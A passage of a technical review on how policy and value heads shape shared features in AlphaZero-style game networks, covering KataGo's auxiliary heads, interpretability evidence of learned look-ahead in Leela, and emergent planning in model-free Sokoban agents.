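Training passes the errors of both the value head and the policy head back through the trunk. A feature in the trunk, such as a number that is high when a king is exposed, may therefore have been learned from the search policy π, the game result z, or both.

### How the two gradients add up

Let h be the numbers that the trunk outputs for a position and θ_T the trunk's parameters. If the loss is a weighted sum of a value term and a policy term, w_v·l_v + w_p·l_p, then

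∂l/∂θ_T = (w_v · ∂l_v/∂h + w_p · ∂l_p/∂h) · ∂h/∂θ_T

Each head supplies a push on every number in h. Training adds the pushes together and changes the trunk according to the sum.

Suppose one number in h is high when a rook sacrifice works, and its current value is 0.4. The value head multiplies it by 0.5, so v is 0.2. The policy head adds twice the number to the raw score of the sacrifice and currently gives the move a probability of 0.05. The search gave the sacrifice 90 percent of its visits, and the player won. The value term then pushes the number up by 2 · (1 − 0.2) · 0.5 = 0.8, and the policy term pushes it up by (0.9 − 0.05) · 2 = 1.7. The trunk is updated using only the sum, 2.5, so the two contributions can't be recovered from its new parameters. If the player had lost, the value term would have contributed −1.2 and the sum would have been 0.5.

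The weights differ between systems. Silver and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight in AlphaGo Zero, Wu multiplied KataGo's game-result term by 1.5, and *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) treats both weights as settings to tune. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence on the trunk. In the example, the policy term pushes twice as hard as the value term, mainly because the policy head multiplies the number by 2 and the value head by 0.5.

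A feature can also start out serving one head and end up serving both. If the value head gives the feature a weight of 0 at first, only the policy term shapes it. Once the feature becomes a good predictor of who wins, training on z raises that weight, and both terms maintain the feature from then on. The finished network looks the same as one in which z shaped the feature first.

A feature's position in the network also doesn't show whether it was learned from search or from game results. AlphaGo Zero's policy head begins by reducing the trunk's 256 numbers at each point of the board to two, and the value head reduces them to one. A researcher can measure which combinations of these numbers each head uses, but a head may use a feature that was learned from the other head's training target. For features in earlier blocks, it is hard to tell even which head uses them, because later blocks carry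 the earlier blocks' output to both heads.

McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in every block of AlphaZero's chess network at many points during training. They fitted simple linear models to predict each concept from a block's activations, and they caution that this method finds correlations, not causes. Timing doesn't separate the two targets any better than location does, because many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, while the network's choice of moves was changing fast. They also predicted the value head's output from the concepts. Material was the most important predictor at first, and king safety and mobility became important much later. So v came to vary with king safety, but the trunk's king-safety features could still have come from training on π, since a player also needs them to choose moves.

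### Do the two heads need the same features?

Many model-free algorithms also share one trunk between an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the two can interfere. If the critic's loss dominates, the trunk may become good at predicting results but poor at supporting better decisions. A dominant actor loss may make the critic inaccurate and destabilise training.

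*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that one shared representation generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. It defines a representation as optimal if a head that uses it can reach the lowest loss the whole network could reach, and no smaller representation allows this.

The earlier pair of positions, which White wins equally often, one by a rook sacrifice and the other by a quiet king move, illustrates the conflict. The smallest representation that works for the value head encodes them identically, but the policy head has to output different moves for them. The reverse happens with two positions where the only sensible move is to recapture on d5, but one is winning afterwards and the other is lost. The policy head can use the same encoding for both, but the value head has to output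 different evaluations. A shared trunk has to keep both distinctions, so it holds more information than either head needs.

That breaks the second condition, but it needn't make either head less accurate if the trunk has spare capacity. The argument also comes from model-free algorithms, where the actor's target doesn't come from search. Still, it suggests that in AlphaZero, features that distinguish moves among equally good positions probably come more from training on π, while features that distinguish good positions from bad ones when the move is obvious probably come more from training on z.

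### Influence through the search and the games

During self-play, the heads would affect each other even if each had its own trunk. The value head's outputs determine the search values q, which shape the visit counts. In the worked example for the policy head, move C had a search value of 0.5 and received a push of +0.63. If the value head had underrated C, so that C's search value was 0, the push would have been −0.02.

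The policy head also influences the value head, but more slowly. When the policy head gives a winning sacrifice more probability, later searches find it sooner, the players choose it more often, and more games from such positions end in wins. The average z rises, and the value head learns the new average. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* describes how the scarcity of independent game results slows the value head's learning, which delays the improvement of the searches that the policy head imitates.

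### Separate and combined networks in AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a trunk by training four networks on the same data, the last 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two had the older convolutional design of 12 layers, and two had the newer one of 20 residual blocks. In each pair, one network had a single trunk for both heads and the other had two full trunks, one per head. All four minimised the same loss, which weighted the policy and value terms equally.

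Combining the policy and value heads in one network slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction, but it reduced the value error and added around 600 Elo when the networks played with search. Switching from a convolutional to a residual design added over 600 more. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain from combining the heads partly to speed, but mostly to regularisation, because serving two purposes pushes the network towards a common representation and discourages it from fitting chance patterns in the data.

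Speed matters because every player had five seconds a move, and a program with two trunks needs about twice the computation for each position. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, doubling the number of searches added about 81 Elo. If the figure for Go is even roughly similar, doubling the speed explains only a small part of the 600 Elo gain, and Silver and colleagues are right to put more weight on the shared representation.

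The fixed data make this a cleaner test than a self-play run, because all four networks learned from the same search policies and game results, so neither head could improve the other's targets. The value head probably gained because game results are much scarcer than search policies. Training on the policies could build features in the trunk that the network couldn't learn from so few results alone. If so, the value head of a combined network predicts results partly from features learned by imitating search, although its own target is model-free.

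The lower move accuracy is weaker evidence of harm to the policy head. Silver and colleagues measured it against human professionals' moves, but the policy head had been trained to match AlphaGo Zero's searches. In the same paper, a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse. Silver and colleagues also measured the value error on professional games.

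Boige and colleagues' value-only network was more accurate than the value head of a two-headed AlphaZero network with the same trunk design. But it learned from one-step backups instead of game results, so the comparison can't show whether leaving out the policy head helped.

### Extra heads and what they add

Many later systems train additional heads on the same trunk. Wu gave KataGo a head that predicts the opponent's reply. Its training target is the search policy recorded on the next turn, and its loss has a weight of 0.15. KataGo never uses this output in play.

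To predict the opponent's reply, the network has to account for the player's own move, which hasn't been played yet. Suppose the player will choose move A 70 percent of the time and move B 30 percent. The search at the next position gives reply X 90 percent of its visits after A and 10 percent after B. The best prediction for X is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Because this head's target is a later move, training pushes the trunk to represent future moves directly, whereas the ordinary policy head can match its target without representing any. In many positions, though, the network can predict the reply by learning a simple pattern, for example that a capture usually provokes a recapture on the same square.

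KataGo's ownership head, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, has the loss

−w · Σ_l Σ_p o(l,p) log ô(l,p)

where o(l,p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it, and ô is the prediction. The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points, so the average over the board counts as much as the game result. The errors are largest where the network misjudged the board, and training corrects the trunk mainly there. Only simple point-by-point layers separate this output from the trunk, so the trunk itself must hold a forecast of the final board. A researcher who finds such a forecast in KataGo has found something that training asked for explicitly.

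Wu measured the benefit in training runs of about two days. KataGo took about 1.3 times as long to reach the same strength without the opponent-reply head, and about 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score heads. The reply head helped little early in training and more later.

The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* predicts the search policy of the next position, again with a weight of 0.15, and the remaining length of the game. The paper reports no long, matched test of whether these heads helped. It describes removing them from the copy of the network that plays, while the trunk keeps the features they helped to build. A published network can therefore contain features trained by a head that has since been removed. Someone who knew only about its policy and value outputs might take a representation of the opponent's reply as evidence that look-ahead had arisen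 without direct training.

The Leela-type transformers of Monroe and Chalmers have other extra heads besides the three value heads described earlier. A soft policy head predicts the search policy at a temperature of 4, which turns visit shares of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 into 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. To match this target, the network must learn more detail about the moves the search visited less. The largest network also predicts which of several ranges the search value falls into. The remaining outputs estimate the size of the value error. None of these heads predicts a later move. The short-term value head does learn from later positions, but its target is their average value.

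| System | Extra prediction | Weight | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Search policy after the next move | 0.15 | Mixed: one real move, then search |
| KataGo | Final owner of each point | 1.5, averaged over the board | Model-free |
| KataGo | Final score, two losses | 0.02 each | Model-free |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | Search policy after the next move | 0.15 | Mixed: one real move, then search |
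| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | Moves left in the game | 0.1 | Model-free |
| Monroe and Chalmers | Search policy at temperature 4 | 8 | Search |
| Monroe and Chalmers, largest network | Range of the search value | 0.1 | Search |
| Monroe and Chalmers | Squared error of the value prediction | 1 | Search |

A larger loss weight doesn't necessarily mean that a head has more influence on the trunk, because the losses have different scales. Monroe and Chalmers note that the soft policy term, despite its weight of 8, stays small compared with the main policy loss.

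### Which head plays better chess?

A program can play from either head without a tree search. Policy play picks the move with the highest probability. Value play evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best position. Monroe and Chalmers compared the two for AlphaZero and for their own largest network. The puzzle score counts a puzzle as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution.

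| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Computation per move (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1620 | 61.0% | 1.77 |
| AlphaZero, value | 1853 | 82.1% | 35.3 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, policy | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, value | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 |

Value play was stronger with both networks. Its lead was 233 Elo for AlphaZero, which corresponds to a score of about 79 percent, and 38 Elo for the newer network, which corresponds to about 55 percent. Although the newer network's lead was smaller, value play missed fewer than half as many puzzles in both cases.

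The value head does not necessarily encode more about each position than the policy head. Value play is a one-move search that runs the network about 20 times per move, by Monroe and Chalmers' estimate. It uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each move, so the value head has one move less to work out. If a rook sacrifice wins, the policy head must detect that before the rook has moved, while the value head evaluates the position after it has moved. The raw policy also learned from visit counts, which include visits to moves that the search was only exploring.

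The newer network's smaller gap could be due to its different architecture, its larger number of parameters, its different training data, or the use of search values to train some of its value heads.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe the value head as the main influence on the move in a program with a full search. The policy head is secondary because the exploration term that contains p shrinks as visits accumulate. They suggest that replacing the value head with a random function would make play almost random, while replacing the policy with equal probabilities would only weaken it somewhat. They give this as an illustration and do not report testing it.

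The formula for visit counts supports the claim about the policy. If moves A, B and C in the policy head's worked example all start with a probability of one third and keep their search values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, a search of 100 simulations gives them about 9, 11 and 81 percent of the visits, so C is still the clear choice. But chess positions often have 30 or more legal moves, at every level of the tree. With equal probabilities, a search of 800 simulations would use most of them on poor moves and look much less far ahead. Neumann and Gros worked with smaller games, such as Connect Four and checkers.

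The effect of a bad value head depends on how it fails. If it gave every position the same value, the search visits would follow the policy's move probabilities, p, and the program would play much like the raw policy. The policy may also make up for weak values. Boige and colleagues suggest this to explain why, in a minimax search without a policy, AlphaZero's values did much worse than their own one-step values.

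### Heads that disagree

AlphaZero's loss function has no term that makes the policy and value heads agree. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) tested whether the heads agree in games small enough to solve exactly. Their tic-tac-toe program played perfectly with search, but its value head made large errors, mostly in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some of these positions, the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

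To measure the disagreement, they turned the value head into a policy by looking one move ahead,

π_v(a) ∝ exp(v(s_a))

where s_a is the position after move a, valued for the player who made the move. They then calculated the KL divergence between the search policy and π_v. To find difficult positions in larger games, they made a trained program play its least-visited move throughout 100,000 games and collected the endgame positions that the value head misjudged badly. They found 10,241 in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average divergence in these positions was 1.41 and 0.975.

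Part of this divergence comes from the measure. Since v lies between −1 and +1, π_v can never be very decisive. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, if both heads are perfect, the search policy puts all its probability on the winning move while π_v gives it only 0.55. The divergence is then 0.59, although the heads agree completely. This may also explain why, in the paper, a tic-tac-toe network trained from random starting positions scored worse on this measure than ordinary AlphaZero, even though it made almost no large value errors.

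The positions in which one head favors the winning move and the other predicts a loss are the better evidence, because they don't depend on the measure. They show that the trunk can carry enough information for one head to respond to a win when the other does not, so finding a feature in the trunk doesn't establish that both heads use it. But the examples come from small networks in positions far from ordinary play, and Grupen and colleagues chose the larger sets because the value head was wrong in them, so the examples don't show how often the heads of a strong chess network disagree.

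Grupen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by changing the training games. Their program sometimes chose its move from π_v instead of the search policy. It also trained on a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each position, using the copy whose value differed most from the original's. In the difficult 4×4 positions, the divergence fell by 76 percent, to 0.327, and the average squared value error fell from 2.63 to 1.20. The original program had played well despite these errors because its search masked them.

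### Experiments that could separate the pressures

The most direct way to find which target produced a feature is to train three networks on the same stored games: one with only a policy head, one with only a value head and one with both. If the feature appears in the value-only network, game results are enough to produce it. If it appears only when there is a policy head, imitation of search is the likelier source. The games must be fixed in advance, because in self-play each head would also change the other's targets. Silver and colleagues came close to this design by training networks with two trunks, but they reported accuracy, error and playing strength, not which features each trunk learned. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the combined network, because a feature that either target could produce may have come mainly from one of them.

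A researcher can also compute the two gradients separately during training and compare their directions, either over the whole trunk or for one feature. In the rook example, this would recover the separate pushes of 0.8 and 1.7. The comparison has to cover the whole run because the average total gradient is close to zero at the end of training. Ignoring weight decay and extra heads, the two average gradients must then cancel, so they would point in opposite directions in the finished network even if they had agreed for most of training.

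A third option is to block the value head's gradient before it reaches the trunk. The value head still learns from the trunk's output, but the trunk's features come only from the policy target, so the value head's accuracy measures how much that target taught the trunk about who wins. Monroe and Chalmers use a similar block on a smaller scale. They stop the loss for predicting the size of the value error from changing the value prediction, which might otherwise drift towards errors that are easier to predict. A value head trained this way would probably forecast less accurately, and in self-play its errors would soon affect the policy through the search, so this experiment also needs fixed games.

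## What look-ahead inside Leela does and does not show

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess network can learn to look ahead within the single pass that turns a board into move probabilities. They studied a 15-layer Leela transformer, using only its policy output and no tree search. They found that in some positions the network represents moves it could play later and uses them to choose the next one. The implications for training depend on which target produced this ability.

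### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the solver of a puzzle plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move. Many of these are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

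- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10 percent or less.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, which suggests that the reply was more or less forced.

The filtering left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent of the original set. Filtering is a sensible way to find out whether look-ahead exists, but the results can't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square that the solver has just moved to, compared with 47 percent in the original set. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17 percent.

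### Three tests of the third move

In every layer, the network stores a separate set of numbers for each square. It scores a move using only the final layer's numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

They tested this first with activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal numbers with numbers from another run and measures the effect on the output. For each puzzle they made one small change to the board, such as removing a pawn. They chose the change so that the full network rated the winning move much lower but the weak network's output hardly changed. Then they ran the full network on the original board, but replaced its numbers for one square in one layer with those it had computed for the altered board.

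Doing this in layer 10 to the third move's landing square, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's landing square, g6 in the example, mattered most in late layers. So information about h4 seems to reach g6 before the network produces its output.

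Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares, could provide the route. Each head has 4,096 attention weights for a given board, one for every ordered pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's was the largest in 29.8 percent of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues set this weight, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5; a drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50 percent down to about 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. But in most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network probably has other routes.

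Another 78 heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads that matched the moving piece. In 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

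Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from a network's internal numbers. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy after layer 12. On a network with random parameters, its accuracy was 15 percent. The score is high partly because the researchers had kept only puzzles with a predictable continuation. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The patching and attention experiments are stronger evidence of that.

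### Longer and alternative lines

Diogo Cruz extended these tests to longer solutions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Patching the fifth move's landing square still affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so seven moves is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

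The effect depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. The fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent had answered each of the solver's earlier moves with a capture on the square just reached. It hardly mattered when it landed on the square the opponent had just moved to, as in a recapture. The layer-12 head responded to an arrangement of squares over moves three to five much as it did over moves one to three. It was most active in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer did more in the rest.

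Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play at a time, so they used the term "look-ahead" rather than "search", which would mean comparing lines. Cruz looked for such comparisons in about 600 puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but the effects were smaller than in the earlier tests, and each group of puzzles he plotted had only 36 to 111 examples.

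In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result for BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with a large set of simpler features and traced which features influenced each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates were largely separate and ran in parallel. Assessing several moves at once is part of search, but a network can do it without looking several moves ahead.

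### An argument from the training target

These results could suggest that planning emerges by itself in a network that learns to win games. An objection to that conclusion goes as follows:

1. Leela's network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move.
2. Its policy head learned from the results of search.
3. What arises under a search target is not evidence of what would arise under a model-free target.
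4. So the finding does not show planning emerging from model-free training.

The conclusion is correct, but the finding is still some evidence about model-free training, and search results were only part of what the trunk learned from. People also dispute whether "look-ahead" is the right word for what the network does.

### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns?

Sceptics accept the measurements but think that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the enemy king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 to block the check, or a black knight that guards h4. Such a pattern depends on what can happen on h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it, and a probe could read the rook's destination from the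 pattern. On this view, the experiments could not have distinguished look-ahead from pattern recognition.

A procedure that plays through moves and checks the result should work on unfamiliar combinations, where a stored pattern would probably fail. One sceptic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. The policy head found the winning first move in about half of them, but the value head's estimate of the chance of winning was only slightly higher for those problems than for the ones the policy head got wrong. If the network had calculated a forced mate, that estimate should have been close to certainty.

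Jenner has replied that there is no sharp boundary between patterns and general algorithms. A pattern that covers one exact arrangement of pieces could be widened to include its mirror image, then captures on g6 by any piece, and so on until it amounts to a general algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, with most of its parameters probably storing knowledge and patterns. But he sees the attention heads as shared machinery for considering future moves in many kinds of position. He also suspects that in the composed problems the network often found the first move partly by luck, which the weak-network filter was meant to rule out.

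Later work supports parts of both views. The layer-12 head handles the same arrangement at different depths, which suggests a shared mechanism, but it does little for other arrangements. Many of the features Lin and colleagues identified in BT4 detect particular tactical patterns, such as squares from which the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

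A more decisive test would remove one tactical motif, such as back-rank mate, from the value head's training data but leave it in the policy head's. If the network computes where its own predicted moves lead, its value head should still detect the win. Jenner expects this to succeed for a narrow motif but is less sure about a broad one, because the result would depend on how much computation the heads share.

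The argument about training needs only that the network computes something about future moves and that its choice of move depends on it. Jenner and colleagues have established this for their puzzles. But the result doesn't always decide the move, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where the final layers override the solution. If the sceptics are right about patterns, the case for spontaneous planning is even weaker.

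### What the search target contained

In the knight puzzle, the policy target would put nearly all its probability on the knight move, because the search would reach the checkmate. Like any such target, it would cover only moves in the current position, so it would not include Black's capture or the rook move that gives mate. As far as is known, the network also had no extra output for predicting later moves, unlike KataGo's.

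The network may have learned the rook move separately. If a game reached the position after Black's capture, the search would have put its visits on the mate, and that position would have become another training example. But nothing in the data linked the two examples, so the network had to learn on its own to use what happens on h4.

The trunk was also trained through the value head, whose target was the game result, perhaps mixed with search values. Jenner and colleagues note that all the mechanisms they found lie in the trunk. Information about h4 also helps a value head predict a win for White in the knight puzzle. The experiments measured only the effect on the policy output, so they don't show whether the value head uses this information. Repeating the patching while recording the change in v would show that, but not which target first led the trunk to compute the information.

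This network also didn't generate its own training games. Jenner and colleagues report that it learned by supervised learning from searches that an earlier model had run. Unlike in ordinary self-play, the results of its own games never shaped its later training. Calling its look-ahead a product of reinforcement learning is therefore misleading, even setting aside the question of search targets.

### What carries over to other targets

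Look-ahead learned from a search target is some evidence about whether model-free training can produce it. The Leela result shows that a transformer of this size can implement look-ahead and that ordinary gradient descent can learn this mechanism. Both are necessary for model-free training to produce look-ahead in the same architecture. If researchers had found no look-ahead in Leela, that would have been a reason to doubt that a noisier target could produce it.

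Finding look-ahead in Leela is modest evidence that model-free training would also produce it in this network, but far short of a demonstration. A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates this. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that model-free training would or would not produce look-ahead. If it would, the probability that training on search targets also does might be 90 percent. If it wouldn't, that probability might be 50 percent. Finding look-ahead in Leela then raises the probability that model-free training would produce it from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 percent.

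The evidence from Leela is limited because a policy gradient is much noisier than a search target. A mechanism that helps only in rare tactical positions might develop under a search target but not under a policy gradient. However, training a value head on game results also somewhat favors look-ahead, as in the earlier example of the rook sacrifice.

The look-ahead mechanism in Leela is emergent in the usual sense, since nobody designed a head that carries information from h4 to g6 and no label specified one. But the incentive to take later moves into account came directly from the designers, who ran a program that looks ahead and trained the network to reproduce its conclusions. Some people worry that planning could appear unasked in systems trained only on outcomes. In that case the incentive would also be a by-product of the task, so Leela isn't an example of it.

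### Planning learned without search

Better evidence for that case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards alone: +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. The agent learned its policy by policy gradient and its value estimates by bootstrapping along the moves it had played. No search ran, either to choose moves or to compute training targets.

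The agent is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one step to the next and updates it three times before each move. The researchers trained probes on each square's part of that state to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. Together these predictions form a plan for the level. The probes did far better than probes given only the board.

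The agent also acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and changed its internal state to represent the long one. It then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. Changing the route of a box in the same way worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases. With random changes of similar size, average success was about a third at best.

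The agent's plans improved with extra time. When it had to wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. On 200 levels designed so that the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the agent solved none without waiting and most after waiting a few steps.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and found a plan inside it that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its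 last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Repeatedly erasing the stored values in the parts that hold these paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other parts. The researchers found the same kinds of structure in four more networks trained from different starting points.

This is stronger evidence of planning than exists for Leela, because it covers how plans are built and revised as well as how they are used. It also shows that model-free training can produce planning. It can't settle whether training on game results contributed to Leela's look-ahead. Sokoban has no opponent, each move changes only neighbouring squares, and the recurrent network can keep working on a plan over many steps, whereas a chess network like Leela's has to allow for an opponent's replies in a single pass.

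The difference in architecture may matter less than it seems. Bush and colleagues also trained a plain residual network on Sokoban, with 24 blocks and no recurrence, which is much closer in design to AlphaZero's trunk. They could decode box movements with probes increasingly accurately up to about layer 10, and the agent's own movements up to about layer 16, as if the network planned the pushes first and its own route afterwards. They call this evidence preliminary and leave open how architecture and environment contribute to planning.

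### A controlled comparison

The comparison proposed earlier for the shared trunk, between networks trained on the same games with only a policy head or only a value head, could also settle the question for chess. It would need a third network trained by policy gradient, and researchers would then repeat the tests for look-ahead on all three:

| Training target | If look-ahead appears |
|---|---|
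| Visit counts only | Imitating search is enough to produce it |
| Game results only, through a value head | Predicting results is enough to produce it |
| Policy gradient from wins and losses | Learning to win is enough to produce it in a policy |

The network trained on results alone has no policy, so the tests would have to measure changes in its value output. A policy gradient normally learns from games played by the current policy, so the network trained this way would have to play its own games from the shared positions. If the stored games came from a searching agent, their results would reflect moves found by search. A second version of the experiment, using games between raw policies, would show how much that matters.

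Differences in strength are the biggest difficulty in comparing training targets. A network trained by policy gradient might fail the tests because it plays badly, as the weak Leela network does on the selected puzzles. A fair comparison would use checkpoints of similar strength and test them on puzzles that all of them solve. Even then, a negative result for one target could mean only that the network needed more training, while a positive result would be informative without further training.

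No such comparison appears to have been published. Miłosz and colleagues came closest to the policy-gradient version when they retrained BT4 on the results of games it played without search. They measured the probability that the network would play an entire forced mate correctly, one position at a time. Without a penalty to keep it close to the original policy, the retrained network became better at short mates, but its probability of completing a mate in five fell to 7 percent of the original network's. With the penalty that worked best, the probability rose at every depth. So training on results alone weakened the network's play in the deepest lines it had learned by imitating search, at least over a short run. However, this doesn't measure look-ahead within a single pass, and because the network started from search-trained parameters, the experiment can't show what training from scratch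 would produce.

Existing networks offer only partial substitutes. The searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned entirely from Stockfish's evaluations, so look-ahead in it would raise the same question. Maia-3, which shares Leela's transformer design but learned from human games, is more useful. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that this network relies on deeper layers when its input specifies stronger players, and compares this to how people plan further ahead as they improve. Testing Maia-3 for the third move would show whether look-ahead can arise when the labels don't come from engine search. But strong human players also look ahead, so a network that imitates their moves still learns from the results of planning.

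## When the network disagrees with its own training target

Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments used puzzles that Leela's network solves. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek studied the same network on puzzles it gets wrong, in a paper first posted in August 2025 and since revised under the title *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. In thousands of positions, the winning move ranked first partway through the network but not at the output. They ran Leela's self-play search on those positions and compared its visit counts with the network's output to find out whether the training target had favored the wrong move.

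### Reading a move from each layer

Their method extends the logit lens, a technique from language model research that applies a network's output head to the numbers in an earlier layer. Each of Leela's layers rescales the numbers, and the policy head was trained on numbers that had gone through every rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the later layers' rescalings but replace everything those layers would add with zero. The policy head then gives a probability for every legal move after each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

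These readings appear to be meaningful, even though the middle layers were never trained to produce a move. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose steadily with depth. The reading after layer 5 reached 993 Elo, layer 10 reached 1,082, layer 13 reached 1,670 and the full network 2,268, with the last layer alone adding almost 600 points.

The middle layers still play weakly, and weak play solves some puzzles by luck or by choosing the most aggressive move. A correct first choice in layer 8 isn't enough to show that the network has calculated the solution.

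### Forgotten puzzles

In one puzzle, a queen captures on f1 with check and forces checkmate on the next turn. The capture has a probability of 88 percent after layer 12, 31 percent after layer 13, and 6 percent at the output, where the top move is a queen retreat to c8.

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done, but kept those where the correct first move was the top choice in some intermediate layer but not at the output. The full network also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles. The same filter left 23,601 puzzles when applied to those the network solves, so forgetting is common in positions of this kind. These counts don't show how common it is in ordinary games, because every puzzle has a single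 winning move and the filter favours surprising ones.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead.

The network seems to look ahead much as it does in solved puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9 percent of the puzzles suitable for the test. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still first after layer 13, the researchers also cut the single attention weight in layer 12 that links the third move's landing square to the first's. This removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights together. Cutting both the single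 weight and a similar one in layer 13 raised the share from 29.9 to 44.4 percent.

Those figures are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. They don't show how many of the remaining solutions came from simpler cues. Look-ahead clearly contributes to a good share of the solutions, but the network then loses the result late in its computation. In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution survives the attention step of the last layer, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must remove it.

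### Recomputing the training target

The policy head learned to match the search's visit counts, so its mistakes on these puzzles have two possible explanations. The search might also have preferred the quiet move, in which case the network reproduced its target. This is a real possibility when the winning move has a low prior probability. Or the search would have found the winning move, and the network failed to match a good target.

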